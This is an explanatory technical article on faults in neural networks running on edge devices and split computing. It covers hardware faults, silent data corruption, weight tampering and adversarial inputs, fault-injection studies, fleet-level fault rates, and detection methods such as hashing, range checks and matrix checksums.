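# Mitigating faults in neural networks on edge devices: hardware faults, tampering and fallback strategies

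## How a model on a device fails, and why the cause decides the response

A neural network passes an input, such as a camera image, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as the label "cyclist". Each layer combines the values it receives with stored numbers called weights, which are learned in training, and passes on an array of values called a feature map. Many such networks run on edge devices, such as phones, cameras, robots, vehicle computers and sensors, which process data close to where it is collected. These devices have to run on little power, often in the heat and within reach of strangers, and may depend on a radio link to a server for part of the work. A wrong output can come from the chip, the stored weights, the link or the scene in front of the camera. These cases can look identical from outside, but they need different repairs, and the right repair for one can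 make another worse.

### Where the model runs

The simplest arrangement puts the whole network on the device. The device's memory holds all the weights, and its processor or accelerator (a chip, or part of one, built to run neural networks quickly) does all the computation. The feature maps never leave the device, so there is no link to fail or be tampered with. According to *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia, 2021), the best networks usually need more computing power and energy than a mobile device has. Designers therefore substitute smaller networks, which are often less accurate.

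Split computing divides a neural network between a device, which runs the first layers (the Head), and a server, which runs the rest (the Tail). Each stores only the weights for its own layers. The device sends the Head's feature map to the server, and the server returns the label. According to Matsubara and colleagues, in most relevant applications the feature map becomes smaller than the original input only in the later layers, so a split that saves bandwidth leaves most of the work on the device. Designers therefore often add a bottleneck, a narrow layer that compresses the feature map before the device sends it. *Where Should Models Run?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant for private data in which the device also runs the last few layers. The server then never holds the final label, but feature maps cross the link in both directions.

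A device can also run its own model and process most inputs locally, sending the rest to a server as either raw input or a feature map. The device holds a complete, usually small, set of weights, and the server holds a larger one. *Enhancing Split Computing and Early Exit Applications through Predefined Sparsity* (2024) describes one version, called early exit, in which a side branch on the device produces a label early and the server refines the result only for some inputs. The traffic on the link therefore varies with what the camera records.

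A delivery robot might classify 10 camera frames a second and have to act on each within 250 ms of capturing it, a deadline after which the label is no longer useful. A frame arrives every 100 ms, so up to three can be in progress at once, and a fault that lasts one second can spoil ten. The robot normally splits ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, between itself and a server. *AI-based Classification of Intentional vs. Unintentional Corruptions in the Split Computing context* (Esposito, Magliano and colleagues, 2025) lists the accuracy of split versions of this network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy is 60.79% when the bottleneck lets through one channel, or two-dimensional layer of values, 73.59% with three channels and 75.70% with nine.

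Suppose the robot uses the three-channel version. If it is as accurate on the street as on ImageNet, it mislabels about one frame in four even when everything is working, so a wrong label alone is poor evidence of a fault. The mobile-network standards that Sun and colleagues cite require an uplink delay below 15 ms for split image recognition, so a link that meets this limit leaves most of the 250 ms for computing.

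### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the terms engineers use to separate the cause of a problem from its effects. A fault is the cause, such as a defective transistor. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state, such as a wrong number in a feature map, that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering correct service. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and an error can disappear before it causes a failure, for example when the program overwrites the wrong value.

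On the robot, the chain might start when one output bit of a multiplier in the accelerator sticks at 1. On frames where that bit should be 1 anyway, the fault has no effect. On another frame, the multiplier produces a number far from the correct one, and the wrong number enters the feature map. Later layers may still remove the error, because many networks replace every negative value with zero, so a value that is too negative does no damage. If the error survives, the Head sends a corrupt feature map to the server. This is a failure of the Head, but an external fault for the Tail, which is working correctly. The Tail then returns "shadow" for a cyclist, and the robot's steering software starts from a false label. Because one component's failure becomes the next one's fault, the problem can appear several steps away from the component that needs repair.

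Avižienis and colleagues also separate content failures, in which the result is wrong, from timing failures, in which it comes too early or too late. For the robot, a correct label that arrives after 300 ms is a timing failure. Every remedy must therefore meet the deadline, because one that restores correct labels too late replaces a content failure with a timing failure.

The most difficult errors to handle are silent data corruptions, in which a system produces a wrong value without crashing or giving an error message. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* describes a case at Facebook in which a fault occasionally caused valid files to show a size of zero. The software failed to decompress those files, and entries went missing from the output database. Meta (2025) reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices in its data centres, compared with one per million for the bit flips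 that engineers traditionally worried about, in which a binary digit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. It does not state the period these rates cover. The devices are servers in managed buildings, and the rate on a robot could well be different.

Other data-centre research helps explain why such errors escape notice. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), which covers graphics processors training language models at ByteDance, found that the defects often appear as a chip ages, and that a chip can pass general stress tests and then fail on particular data. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to catch flips, missed these errors because they arose in the chip's logic. The errors also take forms other than bit flips. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults on a production-class graphics processor, found infinities, values set to zero and results that were not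 numbers, and only a minority of the bit flips changed a single bit.

### The causes

Hardware faults differ in how long they last. *Robust AI* describes transient faults as temporary and non-recurring, from causes such as cosmic rays, electromagnetic interference and power fluctuations. Intermittent faults come and go, often because of loose connections or ageing parts. Permanent faults stay, like the stuck bit in the robot's multiplier. (Avižienis and colleagues use "intermittent" more broadly, to include transient physical faults.) Edge devices are more exposed to hardware faults than most computers. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers lower the voltage to save power, which reduces the margin for error, while heat and ageing reduce it further and tight budgets leave little room for protective circuits.

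How long a fault lasts matters because the simplest remedy, running the model again on the same frame, works only if the fault is transient. A permanent fault causes the same error on the second run. An intermittent fault may not appear on the second run, so a part that is about to fail again can go unnoticed.

The location of the fault matters just as much. A bit flip in a feature map affects one frame, but one in a stored weight affects the computation on every frame until something reloads that weight, even if the particle strike that caused it lasted only an instant. After one minute, the robot has processed 600 frames with the altered network. *AFarePart* (2025) lists memory corruption and transmission noise among the causes of such weight errors, so the error could also have occurred while a model update was downloading.

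Attackers can also corrupt a model deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, so someone who can run code on the device can change weights without write access to them. An intruder with write access can replace the model file. Debnath and colleagues note that Rowhammer-style attacks, and others that disturb the voltage or use electromagnetic pulses, can leave bit-level corruption similar to that from natural faults. The harm can be far greater, though, because an attacker can choose the target. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a Rowhammer attack cut accuracy by up to 99% with a limited number of flips and no knowledge of the model. Reloading the weights fixes accidental corruption, but it does little against an intruder who still has access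 and can repeat the attack, and nothing if the stored copy is the altered one.

Noise on the link causes bit errors and lost packets. Common network protocols check for damage and resend what is missing, so noise tends to cause delays more than wrong values. Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Rethinking Edge-Device Collaborative LLM Inference for 6G AI Edge*, using a split language model that sent 2.3 MB of intermediate values to the server. With 1% random packet loss in each direction, the upload time rose from 175 to 346 ms. The robot's compressed feature maps are much smaller and should be delayed less, but a 346 ms upload would miss the deadline before the Tail had started.

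When someone tampers with the link, they alter the feature map on its way from the robot to the server. The Head computed the map correctly, and the Tail correctly processes what it receives. Resending the map doesn't help, because the attacker can alter the second copy too.

Finally, the input itself may cause the failure. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives it the wrong label. Split computing makes this somewhat easier, since the Head sits on a device that an attacker may be able to take apart and study. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, model an attacker who has a full copy of the Head and can query the Tail but not inspect it. The attacker alters the image slightly, checks the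 label that comes back, and repeats until the label changes. The chip, the weights and the link all work as designed, so repairing them would not stop the attack.

### Matching the response to the cause

Esposito and colleagues (2025) illustrate how the response depends on the cause with an autonomous vehicle that runs the Head on board and the Tail on a server. If the on-board hardware develops a defect, the server can run the whole original network. That could guide the vehicle to a safe place, but latency would rise temporarily because the vehicle has to transmit raw sensor data. If an attacker is corrupting data on the wireless link, the operator can encrypt the link and meanwhile run a lightweight network entirely on the vehicle, with temporarily lower accuracy.

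Each response moves work away from the part that has gone wrong, so confusing the two causes can leave the robot relying on that part. If the software mistakes a defective accelerator for tampering, the robot stops using a working link and runs a weaker network, quite possibly on the same defective accelerator. If it mistakes tampering for a defective accelerator, the robot sends its raw camera frames over the link that the attacker controls. A robot with both problems at once has neither option and should probably stop.

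Still, this is only an illustration in the paper's introduction. The experiments train a classifier to use the feature map to tell the two causes apart, but they don't run either fallback or measure its overhead. The illustration also concerns tampering on the link, whereas the simulated attack alters the image before it enters the Head. Encryption would not stop that attack, because the feature map would already be misleading before it was sent.

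The 2026 follow-up is more consistent on this point. It assumes an intact link and lists self-tests, logging, maintenance or reconfiguration for a hardware fault, and rejecting the input, giving it less weight or acting more cautiously for a crafted input. The swapped cases support the argument Esposito and colleagues make there, that an alarm that doesn't distinguish between causes leads either to needless caution, which reduces performance, or to the wrong countermeasure.

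For the robot, the same reasoning suggests a first response to each cause. The rows on lasting hardware faults and link tampering adapt the 2025 proposal, and the row on crafted inputs adapts the 2026 one. The other rows follow from where the error is and how long it lasts.

| Cause | First response | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transient hardware fault | Run the frame again or drop it | One late or missing label |
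| Intermittent or permanent hardware fault on the robot | Run the whole network on the server | Higher latency, since raw frames cross the link |
| Accidental corruption of stored weights | Reload a verified copy of the model | A pause during loading, then full accuracy |
| Deliberate change to the model | Shut the intruder out, then restore a verified copy; use the server meanwhile | Higher latency until the robot is trustworthy again |
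| Noise on the link | Resend; if labels keep missing the deadline, run a small local model | Delay at first, then lower accuracy |
| Tampering on the link | Run a small local model while securing the link with encryption that also reveals alterations | Lower accuracy until the link is secure |
| Input crafted to mislead the network | Reject the frame or give it less weight, and slow down | Missing labels and a slower robot |

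## Estimating the damage from hardware faults

Most bit flips in a neural network have no visible effect. In *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2022) put the GAP8, a low-power processor for edge devices, in a neutron beam while it ran a small network that reads handwritten digits. In 96.12% of the runs that silently produced wrong numbers, the network still chose the digit it would have chosen without the fault. A flipped bit may barely change the number it belongs to, and later layers often round the change away. An error that reaches the last layer changes the label only if it changes which class scores highest.

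Only the remaining 4% or so of bit flips could harm the robot. Whether a flip is one of them depends largely on which bit it hits and how the network stores its numbers.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Developers usually train networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and its value is ±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127). A weight of 0.05 equals 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so its exponent bits hold 122, or 01111010 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, it adds 128 to the exponent, making it 250, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

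Edge devices often store weights as 8-bit integers instead, which takes a quarter of the memory. Each weight is then a whole number from −128 to 127, multiplied by a scale that many weights share. With a scale of 0.01, the device stores 0.05 as 5, or 00000101. Flipping bit 6, which counts for 64, gives 69 and a weight of 0.69. The sign bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives −123 and a weight of −1.23.

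| Format | Bit that flips | What 0.05 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit float | Lowest fraction bit | 0.05, to within 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 32-bit float | Highest fraction bit | 0.034 |
| 32-bit float | Sign bit | −0.05 |
| 32-bit float | Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| 32-bit float | Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹, in effect zero |
| 32-bit float | Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 8-bit integer | Bit 0 | 0.04 |
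| 8-bit integer | Bit 6 | 0.69 |
| 8-bit integer | Sign bit | −1.23 |

The last two errors are large compared with 0.05, but no single flip can change the 8-bit weight by more than 1.28. A single flip can multiply the floating-point weight by 2¹²⁸, which makes its product with almost any input far larger than every other term in the sum.

That one dangerous bit is nearly always 0 to begin with, because it is 1 only in numbers whose absolute value is 2 or more. In *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, Abumandour (2024) found it set to 1 in only 13 of the 221,794 weights of a small person-detection network. Abumandour then flipped bits one at a time in six floating-point networks and counted the weights in which at least one flip cut accuracy by a tenth or more. The share ranged from 9.6% to 65%, and was 31% for a version of ResNet-50. Each weight has 32 bits, so if only one bit in each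 of those weights is dangerous, a random flip in the ResNet-50 does this much harm about 1% of the time. Almost all the harm came from flips that made weights huge. Only 0.11% of the ResNet-50's weights had a harmful flip that left the weight within the model's normal range.

Abumandour also flipped every bit in 8-bit versions of three networks. Hardly any flip made a noticeable difference, except in a few small stretches of memory where a single flip could make the model worse than random guessing. Those stretches held numbers that the software keeps at 32 bits, mainly biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums. Such numbers took up at most about 4% of the storage across the models in the thesis. Converting the robot's Head to 8 bits would therefore remove most of its exposure to random flips and leave a small region worth protecting separately.

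### Layers, pruning and compression

An error in an early layer can spread through more of the network. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites earlier work that found the lower layers of image networks much more fragile than the higher ones. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, found something similar in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and weigh every patch against the others. They ran six of these networks on the Edge TPU, Google's accelerator for small devices, while exposing it to a neutron beam. The main transformer layers produced errors most often, but errors in the opening step, which turns patches into numbers, were more likely to change the predicted label. This is a problem for split computing, because the device most exposed to faults also runs the layers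 that tolerate them least.

Pruning shrinks a network by removing the weights that matter least, which could make faults in the remaining weights more damaging. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* tested this on a three-layer digit-recognition network by setting random weights to zero. With 40% of the remaining weights zeroed, average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% after 40% pruning and 72% after 80% pruning. These averages show no trend and are too noisy to support much of a conclusion, since the unpruned result had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points over five runs. On a real device, a fault is also more likely to make one weight huge than to zero 40% of them.

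The same paper found that adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist inputs crafted to mislead it, made the network more sensitive to zeroed weights. Defending against such inputs may therefore make a network less tolerant of hardware faults.

Compression in a split network can spread an error in one value across the whole feature map. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Split Computing Deep Neural Networks*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues describe a common scheme in which the device finds the smallest and largest values in the map, assigns them 0 and 255, and rounds everything else to the whole numbers between. If the values normally run from 0 to 6, each step is about 0.024. If a fault raises one value to 6,000, each step grows to about 23.5, so every healthy value rounds to 0 and the server receives a map of zeros with a single 255.

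The same researchers measured such effects by injecting stuck bits into the Head weights of an object detector with a six-channel bottleneck. Without protection, the detector put the wrong label on 16.1% of its boxes and misplaced or misshaped 32.0%. They also cite earlier work in which faults in the device's layers affected up to 85% of predictions on average, though an affected prediction does not necessarily have a wrong label. The robot's bottleneck has only three channels, so a fault that ruins one of them ruins a third of the transmitted map.

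### Injecting faults in software, circuits and chips

Natural faults are too rare to wait for, so engineers use fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and comparing the results with those of a fault-free run. In the cheapest version, a software tool changes a weight or a feature-map value while the network runs. The experiments on bit positions, pruning and split networks all used this method, which is fast enough to test every bit of a small model.

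Software injection can change only the values that a program can access. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, point out that it cannot reproduce a bit flip in the register that tracks the next instruction, or in the settings that control a data transfer. The engineer also has to guess how a hardware error will appear in the program, and usually assumes one random flipped bit.

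Circuit simulation avoids some of that guesswork by running a model of the chip's design. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, simulated an accelerator built around a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data flow in step. The accelerator multiplies 8-bit weights and inputs and adds up the products in 32-bit registers to avoid overflow. In each run, the researchers flipped one random register bit at a random moment and checked whether the network's label changed.

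Flips in the 8-bit registers hardly ever changed the label. Flips in the 32-bit accumulators, which collect the sums for each column of the grid, did the most damage. They can change a number enormously, and each number stays in place long enough for a fault to be likely to hit it. For a simple three-layer digit reader, up to about 25% of accumulator flips changed the label. For LeNet, a small convolutional network, the figure was about 2.5% on the same digits but up to 30% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs.

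Jonckers and colleagues attribute that last jump to the CIFAR-10 network's lower accuracy, 70.8% against 98.6% for handwritten digits, because a less certain network has less margin for error. The robot's network, at 73.59%, is much closer to the CIFAR-10 case, so tests on handwritten digits probably make it look safer than it is. The researchers chose such small networks because simulation is slow.

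*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports simulations, at the level of individual logic gates, of a data-centre graphics processor cut down to two processing blocks and running 63 small test programs. Each run simulated a permanent fault by holding one point in the circuit at 0 or 1. The simulations took more than three million simulator hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, containing some 600 million wrong values.

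Zeros made up 50.68% of the wrong values, ordinary-looking numbers with flipped bits made up 48.31%, and infinities or not-a-number (NaN) results made up only 1.01%. Single-bit flips never exceeded 40% of the bit-flip errors, whereas they made up 72–98% in earlier reports on ordinary processors. Flips were also more common in the low-order bits than in the exponent. The usual software test therefore flips the dangerous exponent bits too often and corrupts too few values at once.

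The errors also formed patterns. This processor runs threads in groups of 32, and wrong values tended to recur every 2, 4, 8 or 16 positions, depending on the faulty unit. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20–75% of a processing block's output. Most of the corrupted values were zeros, because the affected calculation never ran and the output memory kept its initial contents. On a robot that reuses memory between frames, the same fault might leave values from the previous frame instead, which would be harder to spot.

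These percentages describe errors that got through, so they are of little use for estimating how often a fault causes one. The researchers first discarded points in the circuit that a test program could not exercise, which in one example cut 6,925 candidates to 1,507. They also tested permanent faults in a data-centre design, so a small 8-bit accelerator could well have a different mix of errors.

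Tests on a physical chip include everything the simulations leave out, but they don't show where an error began. The neutron beam that both the GAP8 and Edge TPU teams used is nearly a billion times as intense as natural radiation at sea level, so 60 seconds in it equals 1,844 years of normal exposure. *Reliability of Google's Tensor Processing Units for Embedded Applications* reports testing the Edge TPU for the equivalent of more than 30 million years of normal exposure. Both studies found that most errors left the network's answer unchanged.

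Kučerák and colleagues got much worse results with electromagnetic pulses. They tested Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator for image networks, in 256 trials per network, each with one pulse and 512 images. When the pulse came during processing, ResNet-50 was unaffected in 122 trials, lost a little accuracy in 7 and hung in 48. In the other 79, or 31%, accuracy fell from 78% to 2–3% and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The stick reported no error in these cases. Sometimes it gave every image the same label, but at other times the labels still varied, which would make the collapse harder to notice.

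The effect depended on the network. VGG-11, an older design, hung in 103 trials and lost a little accuracy in 41. Even when the stick was idle, with ResNet-50 already loaded, pulses caused a lasting collapse in 68 of 256 trials.

The researchers chose a spot on the chip where pulses were likely to have an effect, so the 31% doesn't indicate how often this happens in service. It does show that the reassuring 96% from the GAP8 applies to a particular kind of fault. A neutron usually upsets one value or a few, while a pulse can disturb many parts of the chip at once, including the loaded model and the settings that control it.

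### From a fault rate to a fleet

Engineers usually quote hardware fault rates per billion device-hours. The expected number of faults is the rate per device-hour, times the number of devices, times the hours each one runs. A fleet of 10,000 delivery robots working 12 hours a day accumulates 43.8 million device-hours a year. At a rate of 100 faults per billion device-hours, the fleet would have about four faults a year.

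Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that natural radiation causes one failure, either a crash or a silent error, in every 2.2 × 10¹⁰ runs of the digit reader. At 4.9 seconds a run, that is about 33 failures per billion hours. Google's product page *Coral technology* lists chip failure rates for the Edge TPU of 9 per billion hours at 55 °C, 27 at 70 °C and 74 at 85 °C. This eightfold increase with temperature matters for a robot in the sun. Google derived these figures from qualification tests, and they cover only the chip.

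Manufacturing defects seem to be a bigger source of silent errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in a thousand chips in Google's data centres causes silent corruption, which matches Meta's figure. Accelerators known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days. Spread over all chips, that is 916 per billion hours.

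Meta's training of the Llama 3 language model offers a rough check. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), which collects published failure figures, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* attributes 1.4% of these to silent corruption, which is about six interruptions, or 280 per billion processor-hours. The estimate includes only corruption that somebody traced, so it is not surprising that the rate is about a third of Google's.

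Field data on consumer devices exist, but they cover crashes. *Cycles, Cells and Platters* (Nightingale, Douceur and Orgovan, 2011) studied about 950,000 personal computers over eight months of 2008. Among machines that ran for at least 30 days in total, 1 in 190 crashed because of a processor fault. That is between 900 and 7,300 first crashes per billion hours, depending on how long those machines ran. One-bit memory errors crashed 1 in 1,700, but the method could detect them in only about 1.5% of memory.

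More recent data include phones. Mozilla engineer Gabriele Svelto, posting as gabrielesvelto, reported in March 2026 that about 25,000 of the 470,000 crash reports sent by the Firefox browser in one week showed signs of a bit flip. A rate per device-hour can't be calculated from these reports, because users choose whether to send them and Mozilla can't trace them to individual machines. The only field rates found for silent corruption are from data centres, and applying them to robots is a guess.

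| Type of fault | Rate per billion device-hours | Expected per year in 10,000 robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes and silent errors from neutrons, GAP8 | 33 | 1.5 |
| Chip failures at 70 °C, Edge TPU | 27 | 1.2 |
| Silent errors from defective accelerators, Google data centres | 916 | 40 |
| First crashes from processor faults, 2008 computers | 900–7,300 | 39–320 |

At Google's rate, the 40 silent errors would come from about ten robots with defective chips, each producing around four wrong outputs a year. This treats Google's median as an average, so a few very bad chips could push the total much higher. Crashes were also clustered in the 2008 computers, where the chance of another processor crash after the first was 1 in 2.9. A robot that has failed once is therefore a much better candidate for inspection than one chosen at random.

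The expected damage is the number of faults multiplied by the chance that each changes a label and by the number of frames it affects. If all 1.5 neutron failures a year were silent, each affected one frame and 4% changed the label, the whole fleet would have one frame with a changed label about every 17 years. A single collapse like those on the Neural Compute Stick would spoil nearly all of the 36,000 frames that one robot processes in an hour. For lasting faults, the damage depends mostly on how long they go unnoticed.

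## Detecting wrong results and corrupted weights

The robot has no correct labels to check against, so its software has to look for indirect signs of a fault, such as a label that never arrives, a weight that has changed or a checksum that does not match. Engineers judge a detector by its coverage (the share of harmful faults it catches), its false alarm rate and its overhead (the extra time or memory it needs). Coverage depends on the fault model, meaning the kinds of fault the researchers injected, so a detector that catches nearly every random bit flip may still miss most deliberate ones.

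### Missing labels and altered weights

The detector with the least overhead is a watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm if an expected signal does not arrive in time. The robot could start one for each frame and set it to 200 ms, which would leave 50 ms to slow down before the deadline if no label arrived. A watchdog catches crashes and hangs but misses wrong labels that arrive on time. In the pulse tests by Kučerák and colleagues, it would have caught the hangs but not the silent collapses in accuracy.

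Hashes reveal changes to the stored weights. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and a change to the data almost always changes the value. The operator computes the hash of the correct weights once, and the device later recomputes it and compares the two. The check can reveal a flipped bit before it changes any label, and it raises no false alarms while the weights and the stored hash are intact. But it can't reveal errors in the calculations, and it covers only the copy of the weights that the software reads. If a pulse corrupts the copy inside a USB accelerator, the hash of the copy in the robot's main memory still matches.

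In *HASHTAG*, Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021) made hashing fast enough to run alongside every inference (each run of the network on an input). Their software reads a layer's weights one byte at a time, combines each byte with the running hash, and looks up the result in a shuffled table of 256 numbers. The final 8-bit hash always changes if one weight changes, but if several change, a later change has a 1 in 256 chance of cancelling the earlier ones. To save time, the software hashes only the layers where a changed weight would do the most harm.

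The fault model assumes an attacker who uses Rowhammer to flip the most damaging bits. In ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the robot's network, an average of eight flips reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Hashing between one and five layers detected every attack on six networks, with no false alarms. On a Jetson TX2, a small embedded computer, the check took 0.1–1.8 ms, compared with 59–241 ms for inference on the computer's graphics processor.

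The tests did not include random bit flips, which can occur in any layer. The robot would have to hash the whole Head to catch them, but it could spread the work over many frames. If the Head had 20 layers, hashing one per frame would cover all of them every two seconds.

*RADAR* (2021) describes a finer-grained check that computes a 2-bit signature for each small group of weights as the device fetches them, so a mismatch shows roughly where the change is. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, it caught 96–98% of the bit flips in two networks and added 2–5% to the running time. Both methods rely on keeping the reference values out of the attacker's reach. An intruder who can replace both the model and its hash will pass the check, so secure systems also use digital signatures.

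### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs a stored input through the network and compares the result with the correct output. It tests the weights, accelerator and software together, so it can catch a defective multiplier or a corrupted copy of the weights inside the accelerator. The robot could test its Head without the server by comparing feature maps.

Köylü, Reinbrecht and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built such a test, the Delta detector, in *Deterministic and Statistical Strategies to Protect ANNs against Fault Injection Attacks* (2021). It raises an alarm if any of the 1,000 output values for a stored image differs from the original. They tested it on three image classifiers with one, five or ten random bit or byte errors in the weights and biases. The errors were assumed to last until the test ran. Delta raised no false alarms and caught 64–84% of single errors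 and at least 98.6% of the cases with five or ten. The paper gives its coverage as 99.9–100% because nearly all the errors it missed left the label unchanged.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers seem to have used each test image as its own reference. An error can hardly change an image's label without also changing its output values. On the robot, the stored image would differ from the camera frames, so an error might change the output for a frame showing a cyclist in the rain but not for the stored image. Using several varied test images would reduce this risk.

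Running Delta with every inference added 99–100% to the processing time. Running it once a second on a robot that does 10 inferences a second would add about 10%.

### Limits on intermediate values

Range checks detect abnormally large values. Before deployment, engineers run many ordinary images through the network and record the largest and smallest values each layer produces. The software then raises an alarm whenever a value falls outside those limits. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) places limits at several points in the network because a small error can grow quickly from one layer to the next.

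Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how well these limits detect one random bit flip per image in networks that use 32-bit floating-point numbers. In ResNet-50, the limits caught 99.7% of the weight flips that changed a label and all such flips in the feature maps. False alarms were rare, although in VGG-16, 18% of the alarms for feature-map flips were for images that still got the right label. The paper gives no comparable timings, but each check only compares a value with two stored numbers.

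Range checks work so well here because the highest exponent bit caused 99.8% of the label changes from weight flips in ResNet-50, but 8-bit integer weights do not have this bit. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, injected faults into an 8-bit classifier and found that the largest value stayed within the normal range whenever the label changed, so a simple limit would have missed every case. Converting the Head to 8 bits therefore removes the out-of-range values that make harmful flips easy to find. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, add that each remaining bit matters more in a quantized network.

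More sensitive methods check the overall pattern of values. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) add up each channel of a feature map and check how the totals are distributed. A memory fault usually makes a few totals huge, while blur or noise in the image shifts many of them slightly. They tested the method on both kinds of problem, modelling memory faults as single bit flips in 32-bit numbers. It caught about 98% of the cases that changed a result, and about 96% of its alarms were correct. Checking just two or three layers added 0.3–1.6% to the running time of large object detectors but 10.7% to that of ResNet-50, which needs less computation per image.

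The 96% comes from a test set with about two faulty images for every healthy one. On a robot, where almost every frame is healthy, even a low false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than true ones.

The second Delft detector, called Sigma, has this problem. It measures the share of values in each layer that are above zero and raises an alarm when that share is unusual, for example more than three standard deviations from the mean. It added less than 2% to the running time. With the best settings, it raised false alarms on 1.6–3.8% of healthy images, depending on the network. At 600 frames a minute, the robot would have 10 to 23 false alarms a minute.

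Köylü and colleagues report coverage "typically above 96%" for both detectors, but they count a missed error as covered if it did not change the label. With a single error in AlexNet, an older image classifier, only 1.7% of errors changed the label, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98.3%. Sigma scored 99.2%, so it caught about half of the errors that changed the label. Across the three networks and one to ten errors, the same calculation gives detection rates of 53–94% for these errors.

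### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a neural network's work consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), usually one of weights and one of input values. A checksum can test such a product without repeating it, because adding up rows before a multiplication gives the same totals as adding them up afterwards. Take two small matrices, written row by row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], so AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

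The columns of A add up to [4, 6]. Multiplying these sums by B gives [4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8] = [62, 72], which must match the column sums of AB. Those are 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72, so they match. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. These match the row sums of AB, 19 + 22 and 43 + 50.

Now suppose a fault changes the 50 to 54.

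| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 54 | 97 | 93 |
| Actual column sum | 62 | 76 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Only row 2 and column 2 fail, so the error is where they cross. Both sums are 4 too high, so subtracting 4 restores the 50.

This repair works only if there is a single error. Simulated faults in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* often corrupted many values at once. The sums would usually still reveal such a fault, but the software would have to recompute the product. Errors can also cancel out. If one entry is 4 too high and another in the same column is 4 too low, the column sum is correct and only the row sums are wrong.

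For matrices this small, the row and column checks together take eight multiplications, as many as the product itself. But multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, while the two checks take only 2n², plus some additions. For n = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications for the product and two million for the checks.

The measured overhead is higher, partly because the processor has to read the matrices again. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026), in *V-ABFT*, measured an average overhead of 12% on a data-centre accelerator. Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026), in *Sketching the Error, Not the Product*, timed a related check on a data-centre graphics processor. The check took 0.78–3.06 ms and the matrix products took 0.35–12.47 ms, so checking the fastest product took more than twice as long as computing it.

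Rounding can hide an error from a check that computes a sum in two ways and compares the results. Many accelerators use BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format with so few fraction bits that it can store only multiples of 8 between 1,024 and 2,048. If the correct sum is 1,502 and an error makes it 1,506, both round to 1,504 and the error disappears. The two calculations also round differently, so their results can differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. The software therefore has to ignore differences below some threshold, and it misses any error smaller than that.

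Gao and colleagues calculate the threshold from the mean, largest and smallest values in the matrices. They modelled a fault as a single bit flip in the finished matrix product. For BF16, they had no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setting and caught more than 99.8% of flips in the five highest exponent bits, but at most 20% of flips in the lowest exponent bit. Larger matrices accumulate more rounding error. On one type of data, the share of flips caught in the third-lowest exponent bit fell from 73% to zero when the matrices grew to 4,096 rows and columns. A flip in that bit multiplies or divides an entry by 16.

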